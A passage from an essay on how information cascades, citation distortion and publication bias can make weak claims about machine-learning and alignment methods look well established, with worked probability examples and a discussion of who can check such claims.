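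With tests that are right 70% of the time, the first two engineers start a correct cascade with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the process starts again. The chance of eventually ending up in the correct cascade is therefore 0.595/0.79, or 75%. In general, for tests that are right with probability *p*, it is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

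Seeing everyone else's choices raised accuracy only from 70% to 75%. If 25 engineers had published their test results and followed the majority result, they would have been right about 98% of the time.

A respected first adopter can make the group slightly less accurate. If everyone knows that the first engineer's test is a little more accurate than their own, the second engineer copies her without tossing a coin, and so does everyone else. They all then depend on one test, and the group's accuracy falls back to about 70%. A famous laboratory that adopts a method early could have this effect even without promoting the method.

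*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of work on the idea. In one field experiment, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices over their own information. When researchers ran several separate online music markets where people could see earlier downloads, songs popular in one were often not popular in another. These studies show that people copy one another, but they don't show that engineers do so when choosing training methods.

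Two of the model's assumptions fit machine learning poorly, because researchers publish results as well as choices, and an engineer who doubts a method can often run another test. Each cascade also rests on so little evidence that one good public test can break it. The original model fits best where a test costs too much to repeat, and the later review notes that people copy more when they have to pay for their own information.

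Published results don't fully remove the problem either. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with two options, one worth 1 or −1 and the other worth 2 or −2. Once early users find that the first is worth 1, nobody may want to risk trying the second, even if it is worth 2. In machine learning, this would leave people using a decent method while a better one went untested. They would correctly believe that their method works, but it would be wrong, or at least unjustified, to believe that it is the best.

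### A claim that grew through citations

Cascade models are hypothetical, but in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced a claim through a real literature. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, builds up abnormally in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and damages those muscles. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and followed the citations they used for it.

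Only ten of the papers contained data on whether the protein and related molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the rest. A typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

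The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these data, or about 50 each, and the six critical papers received about two each. Nobody had refuted the critical findings. Other researchers mostly didn't mention them, and neither did the supportive laboratory, which had produced two of the critical papers.

Reviews did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted "citation paths", chains of papers in which each cites the next to support the claim. Four reviews from one research group were on 95% of these paths. Some statements also became more certain as they were repeated. One paper had suggested that the protein *may* appear early in the disease, and later papers cited it as saying that the protein does appear first. Of 37 citations supporting that idea, nine led to papers that didn't discuss the timing.

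Papers without data repeated the claim, their readers cited them, and the claim came to look well supported. Critics of secondary coverage fear a similar process, but here specialists caused it in their own literature.

The network's count of 220,553 supportive citation paths sounds more dramatic than it is, because paths multiply quickly and all of these came from only 636 supportive citations. Greenberg measured what papers stated, so we don't know what their writers privately believed, and he ran no experiments on whether the claim was true. His study covers one claim about one disease, so it can show that the process happens but not how often.

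A claim about a training method would probably not survive in this way for 15 years. Muscle samples from patients are scarce, but thousands of people can download a model and try DPO on it, and many of them would notice if the method did nothing. Claims about rare or dangerous behaviour are more like the claim about the muscle disease, since few people can test them and nothing visibly breaks if they are wrong. Nobody seems to have mapped the citations behind an alignment claim, though one person could do it for a well-known result in a few weeks.

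### When failures stay unpublished

Readers who find and weigh every published paper can still reach the wrong conclusion if failures seldom appear in print. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests a claim repeatedly until it is nearly certain whether the claim is true. (One of the four researchers is Carl Bergstrom, the critic of the Berkeley press release.) In the model, all positive results appear in print but only some negative ones do, and readers update their beliefs as if nothing were missing.

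Suppose a useless method passes a test 5% of the time by luck, and a good method passes 80% of the time. Readers multiply the odds that the method works by 0.80/0.05, or 16, for each positive paper, and divide them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for each negative one.

If researchers test the useless method 100 times, they will get about five positive results and 95 negative ones. If they publish all the positive results but only 5% of the negative ones, readers see about five papers of each kind. Each positive paper shifts belief more than each negative one, so together the ten papers multiply the odds that the method works by about 430. Readers who started undecided are then almost certain that it works.

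Readers who knew about the missing papers would draw the opposite conclusion. They would expect positive papers even for a useless method, so each one would only roughly double the odds that the method works. Good methods rarely produce negative papers, so each of those would divide the odds by about 40. The same ten papers would then divide the odds by more than three million.

With these error rates, belief in a useless method tends to rise if less than about 9% of negative results appear, and to fall if more do. Below that threshold, demanding more evidence doesn't help, because each new paper raises belief in the useless method on average. If useless methods really pass 25% of the time while readers still assume 5%, the threshold rises to about 59%. In machine learning, weak baselines and picking the best of many runs could easily raise the pass rate that much.

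The best estimate of how often negative results get published comes from medicine. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of registered antidepressant trials in which researchers published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative. Experiments with training methods have no comparable register, so nobody knows the figure for alignment.

Secondary coverage can leave out so many negative results that it misleads its readers, even when the literature includes enough of them to lead readers to the truth. Suppose researchers publish 20% of their negative results, and digests cover those papers 40% as often as positive ones. Someone who read every paper would tend towards the truth, but someone who read only digests would see 8% of the negative results and would slowly become convinced of something false, even if every digest were accurate.

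The model assumes that readers never correct for missing failures, which is too pessimistic for machine learning. Two-thirds of the NLP researchers thought that most work in their field was dubious, so they were presumably discounting some of it. Researchers also usually stop testing a claim before they settle it, which leaves many claims neither accepted nor rejected.

In another version of the model, negative results become easier to publish as a claim becomes more widely believed, and the community accepts far fewer false claims. Machine learning seems to have some of this protection. Anyone who invents a new method has a reason to show that it beats the current favourite, and the large comparisons that found little difference between DPO variants appeared once those variants were well known. The protection is imperfect, because people promoting a rival method may tune the favourite badly.

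### Learning from one's own results

In all of these accounts, the false belief lasts because people can't check the claim or don't try. People who train models can test a method on their own data, and if it fails they will drop it, however many digests praised it. This is the strongest objection to the last step of the argument, and the history of DPO largely supports it.

But engineers learn more slowly when they start out overconfident. Suppose an engineer's own test has the error rates from the previous example, so a failure should divide the odds that the method is useful by 4.75. An engineer who counted the paper once starts at 3 to 1, and a single failure lowers her probability to 39%. An engineer who counted five digests starts at 243 to 1. He needs four failures before he thinks the method is probably useless, and after the first he will probably blame his settings. If each test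 is a training run that takes a week, he reaches that conclusion three weeks later than she does.

Private tests are also least informative in the same cases as papers. An engineer will quickly notice if a method ruins a model's ability to write code, but detecting a one-point gain in win rate would take a larger test than most companies run. Engineers who use the same software also share its errors, so with the DeepSpeed bug, their separate experiments would have agreed with one another and with the misleading papers.

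The objection fails completely or almost completely for several groups. Researchers with little computing power may be able to try a method on a small model, but methods rank differently at different model sizes, so these researchers have to rely on other people's reports of how it performs on a large one.

Newcomers have no results of their own yet, so they need others to tell them what is worth learning. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual guide meant partly to orient new researchers, warns that its writers are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. That is more time than most digests can spend, but not enough to rerun any experiments. Newcomers also have to guess what established researchers think. Michael and colleagues worry that someone early in their career may avoid an important topic because they believe, perhaps wrongly,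 that the community doesn't value it.

Funders decide which methods get tested, usually without testing any themselves. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals that mentioned the muscle disease claim and found biased citations or invented support in eight. In alignment, funders can ask experts, and the ratings in *Expert Survey* are meant to guide investment. But no expert has run experiments in all 105 research areas the survey covers. Outside their own specialties, the experts must be relying largely on what they have read or heard, so their agreement could again reflect one source counted many times.

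Policymakers are in a similar position, and a law based on a mistaken belief is harder to reverse than a choice of training method. Governments with their own testing body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can check some claims directly, but others have to rely on companies' reports and secondhand accounts of those reports.

Even engineers at leading laboratories lose much of their advantage in judging safety claims, because their own results come from staged tests much like those in the paper.
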